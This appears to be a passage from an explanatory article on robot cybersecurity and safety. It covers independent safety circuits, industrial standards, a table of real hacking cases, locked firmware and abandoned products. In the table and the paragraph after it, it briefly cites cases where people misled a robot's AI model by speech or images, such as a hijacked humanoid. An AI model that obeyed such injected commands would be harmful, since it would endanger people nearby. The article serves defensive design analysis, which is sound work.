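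A mower's blade interlock, the tilt and lift sensors that stop its blades, should act directly on the blade motor rather than through the main computer. Obstacle detection is a poor substitute. *Mova LiDAX Pro 800 Review* (Davis, 2026) found one robot mower's obstacle avoidance bad enough to be a possible hazard even without an attacker. Setting the blades well back from the edge of the body gives some protection even if every sensor fails.

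A maker can also require somebody to press a button on the mower before the blades start, which a remote intruder cannot do. But people buy robot mowers so that they don't have to be present. As a compromise, the owner could approve a week's schedule at the mower, and a separate controller could keep the blades off at all other times. An intruder who took over the mower during its scheduled hours could still use the blades.

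Some safeguards need no electronics. Window-cleaning robots usually come with a safety rope, which can catch the robot if an attacker turns off its suction, provided the owner has attached the rope. A quick-release strap lets the wearer get out of a malfunctioning exoskeleton.

### What industry already requires

Factories have used separate safety circuits for decades. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has a new edition from 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the changes include requirements for cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The new edition also divides robots into two classes with different safety requirements and gives a method for measuring the maximum force of robots in Class I, the less powerful group.

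IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment, lists new clauses on local and remote control and on a "single point-of-control". The latter is meant to let only one source command the robot at a time, so nobody can start it remotely while a technician is working beside it. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 lacked this protection, since an intruder could join a session unnoticed while the operator was still connected.

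The standard also sets minimum levels of reliability for safety functions. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot controls maker KEBA, gives three ways to meet the minimum. One is to show that the chance of a dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation.

Makers now have to assess cybersecurity risks. An engineer who worked on the revision writes in ELE Times that it refers to IEC TS 63074, a technical specification that relies on IEC 62443. He would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443 itself.

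IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, defines four levels of protection, ranging from protection against accidental misuse to protection against well-funded and highly motivated groups. From the second level up, a device must check that its updates and start-up software are authentic. A factory can therefore ask for a robot that meets a stated level, but households have no comparable scale to use when choosing one.

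Few of the machines in this account fall under ISO 10218. Standards New Zealand's *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists the uses that Part 1 excludes:

- consumer products, such as robot vacuums, mowers and home humanoids
- service robots in places open to the public
- airborne robots, including drones
- military and police robots, such as the Vision 60
- medical robots and aids for people with physical impairments

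Some consumer robots have their own safety standards. IEC 60335-2-107 covers robot mowers, including their lift sensors and stop buttons, and its parent standard for household appliances has addressed remote communication since 2020. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including exoskeletons. But the industrial rules connect safety and security more closely than most consumer rules do. They are also written for workplaces with fences, trained staff and a responsible employer, so makers of home robots could adopt the principles but not the whole standard.

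### Why accident protection may fail against an attacker

The figure of 258 years applies to random faults, such as a relay wearing out, and does not account for deliberate attacks. If a hidden command can disable a safety function, the function will fail whenever an attacker sends that command, however reliable its parts are.

Duplicating safety channels has the same weakness. If two channels each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and their faults are unrelated, they will fail together once in a million times. But if both run the same software, an attacker may need only one flaw to disable both. A flaw in a shared design could also affect thousands of robots at once, whereas accidents tend to happen one at a time.

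Convenience features such as remote reset can also be dangerous. A remote reset lets the owner restart a mower that has stopped for no good reason at the far end of a field, but it could also let an intruder cancel a safety stop. Sensors are unreliable too if an intruder controls software that can change their readings before the safety function receives them.

*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that safety filters, software meant to keep humanoid robots from colliding with people and objects, can fail when someone exploits their weaknesses.

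In 2017 intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a problem and shut down part of the plant, and nobody was hurt. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Similarly, workers had not put their personal locks on the gate at the Ajin plant in Alabama, where Regina Elsea died. A physical safeguard is hard to defeat from a distance, but it works only if people use it, so a home robot should return to the safe setting by itself.

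### The cases against the safeguards

The table shows how much each group of safeguards would have changed the outcome. "Access checks" covers unique credentials, ownership checks, authenticated setup and remote support that is off by default. "Approved software" covers signed updates, secure boot and protected keys. "Motion limits" covers independent stops, speed and force limits, interlocks and mechanical protection.

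| Case | Access checks | Approved software | Motion limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbo mower | Would have prevented: the server would refuse commands from strangers | No effect: the maker's own software obeyed the commands | Would have limited: contact could cut the power, though perhaps with the mower on top of someone |
| DJI Romo vacuums | Would have prevented: each login would open only its owner's vacuum | No effect: the fault was on DJI's servers | No effect: the harm was to privacy |
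| Shark vacuums | Would have prevented: each certificate would work for one vacuum | Would have limited: a protected chip makes certificates harder to copy | No effect: cameras and maps would still be exposed |
| Ecovacs vacuums | Would have limited: the intruders probably had passwords, but a proper PIN check protects the camera | No effect: an intruder with a password needs no altered software | No effect: a slow vacuum can still shout abuse |
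| Unitree Go1 | Would have prevented: the tunnel would open only if the owner agreed | No effect: Unitree installed the tunnel itself | Would have limited: a stranger could not exceed a safe speed |
| UniPwn | Would have prevented: the robot would ignore strangers' setup messages | Would have limited: changes might not survive a restart | Would have limited: root access would not remove the limits |
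| UniBLEed | Would have limited: this blocks the Bluetooth route but not the one through the local network | Would have limited: lasting changes would be harder | Would have limited: protection against collisions would stay on |
| Humanoid hijacked by speech | No effect: the AI assistant listens to anyone nearby | Would have limited: the movement software would be harder to alter | Would have limited: punches would be weaker |
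| Go2 misled by speech and images | No effect: the attack needed no login | No effect: the robot ran its normal software | Would have limited: the robot could misbehave only at low speed |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | Would have prevented: the motors would ignore a stranger's phone | Would have limited: the device would reject altered firmware | Would have limited: the motors could not strain the wearer's joints |
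| HOBOT window cleaner | Would have prevented: it would ignore a stranger's phone | Would have limited: it would reject altered firmware | Would have limited: a rope can catch it if it falls |
| Armed hobby drones | No effect: the attacker is the authorised user | No effect: the normal software still flies the drone | No effect: the explosive does the damage |
| Lebanese pagers | No effect: the attack needed no login | No effect: the supplier would have controlled the keys | No effect: a pager has no moving machinery |

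Access checks would have prevented seven of the 13 cases and limited two more. Most of these checks are well established. Sabouri rates protections for robots' communications at 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but defences against misleading what a robot sees or hears at only 3 to 5. These less mature defences are the relevant ones in the two cases where people got past the AI model by what they said or showed to it. Access checks would have had no effect in those cases, and motion limits would have helped most.

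Measures that allow only approved software to run would not have fully prevented any of these cases, but they are more useful than this suggests. The attackers had easier ways in than replacing a robot's firmware. Altered firmware may become more attractive to attackers once makers fix their login checks.

The marks also assume that the maker builds each safeguard correctly, so they are likely to overstate how much the safeguards would have helped. DJI's Romo had security certificates and Ecovacs had a PIN, but neither stopped strangers from accessing the cameras. The right check is also easy to choose after a researcher has explained which one was missing.

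A login check on an armed drone helps the attacker, because it keeps others from taking control of the machine. A hardware root of trust, a protected chip that can prove which company made a device, might have helped a little with the exploding radios. Counterfeit Icom radios would have failed the test if the real ones had contained such chips. The pagers carried a properly licensed brand, and their supplier could have given them valid keys. Such a chip also cannot detect explosives added to a genuine device.

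### Does locked firmware take control away from owners?

Repairers, researchers and many owners object that secure boot protects the maker's control as much as the buyer's safety. If a robot runs only software signed by its maker, the owner cannot remove an unwanted feature or fit a part the maker has not approved. Some owners of robot vacuums install Valetudo, free software that replaces the maker's cloud and keeps the robot's data at home. Installing it requires root access, which secure boot can block.

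A safeguard can go wrong, as one did in Yarbo's robots, which restored the company's remote-access software after owners removed it. Yarbo says the feature was meant to prevent accidental damage to important services. Hollister thinks the company is right to lock down its robots now, even though this also keeps out people who want to check its repairs.

A maker can use secure boot and still let owners run their own software. Google's Chromebook laptops normally run only approved software, but an owner at the keyboard can switch on a developer mode. The laptop then erases its stored data and shows a warning whenever it starts. A robot could do the same with a switch inside its case. A remote intruder could not reach the switch, and a later buyer would see the warning. The separate controller for blades, speed and force could stay locked, so an owner experimenting with navigation software would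 not remove the protection for other people.

This arrangement still has drawbacks. Someone with access to the home, such as an abusive partner, could flip the switch. Repairers might need the maker's help to replace the safety controller, so the maker would have to sell parts and pairing tools at a fair price. No published study seems to compare attacks on locked and unlocked robots, so it is unclear how much security the lock itself provides. The benefit of outside access is much better documented, because independent researchers found most of the flaws described here. Makers that lock their robots should therefore supply unlocked units to researchers.

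### Abandoned robots and slow recalls

Every safeguard that relies on the maker's servers or updates lasts only as long as the maker supports it. Vorwerk, a German appliance company, closed its robot vacuum maker Neato in 2023 and promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years. In 2025 it said it was ending the service because security standards and regulations had become too demanding. The vacuums could still clean at the press of a button, but the app stopped working.

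Buyers can rarely find out in advance how long a product will receive software updates. In 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff checked the web pages of 184 smart products, and nearly 89% of the pages omitted this information.

Some measures can partly make up for the loss of a robot's maker. When Embodied, which made a children's companion robot called Moxie, ran out of money in late 2024, it released software that let owners run the robot through a computer at home. A maker could prepare for this from the start by making basic functions work without the cloud and leaving its code and keys with a trustee. The trustee would have to protect the signing key, because anyone who stole it could send altered firmware to robots that no company was monitoring.

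Independent stop buttons, blade guards and safety ropes don't need a server or updates, so they keep working after the company closes. This is a good reason not to rely on software alone for a machine that may stay in a garden for ten years.

Even a maker that is still in business cannot repair every robot at once. Yarbo's ownership check needed no action from customers, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10557*, but they had to update the app, and the new credentials required new firmware. Hollister reported in May that new root passwords had reached the first 1,000 machines, with others to follow in stages.

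A recall is much slower, because it depends on owners hearing about the fault and sending something back. Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that recalls had corrected only about 6% of the affected products already in consumers' hands. Many of those products were cheap, and people may have thrown them away without telling anyone, so the rate for a $5,000 mower would probably be higher. The maker of a connected robot can also contact owners through the app or turn the machine off remotely. But it can't add a missing circuit remotely, so the independent stop and the blade interlock have to be built in at the factory.
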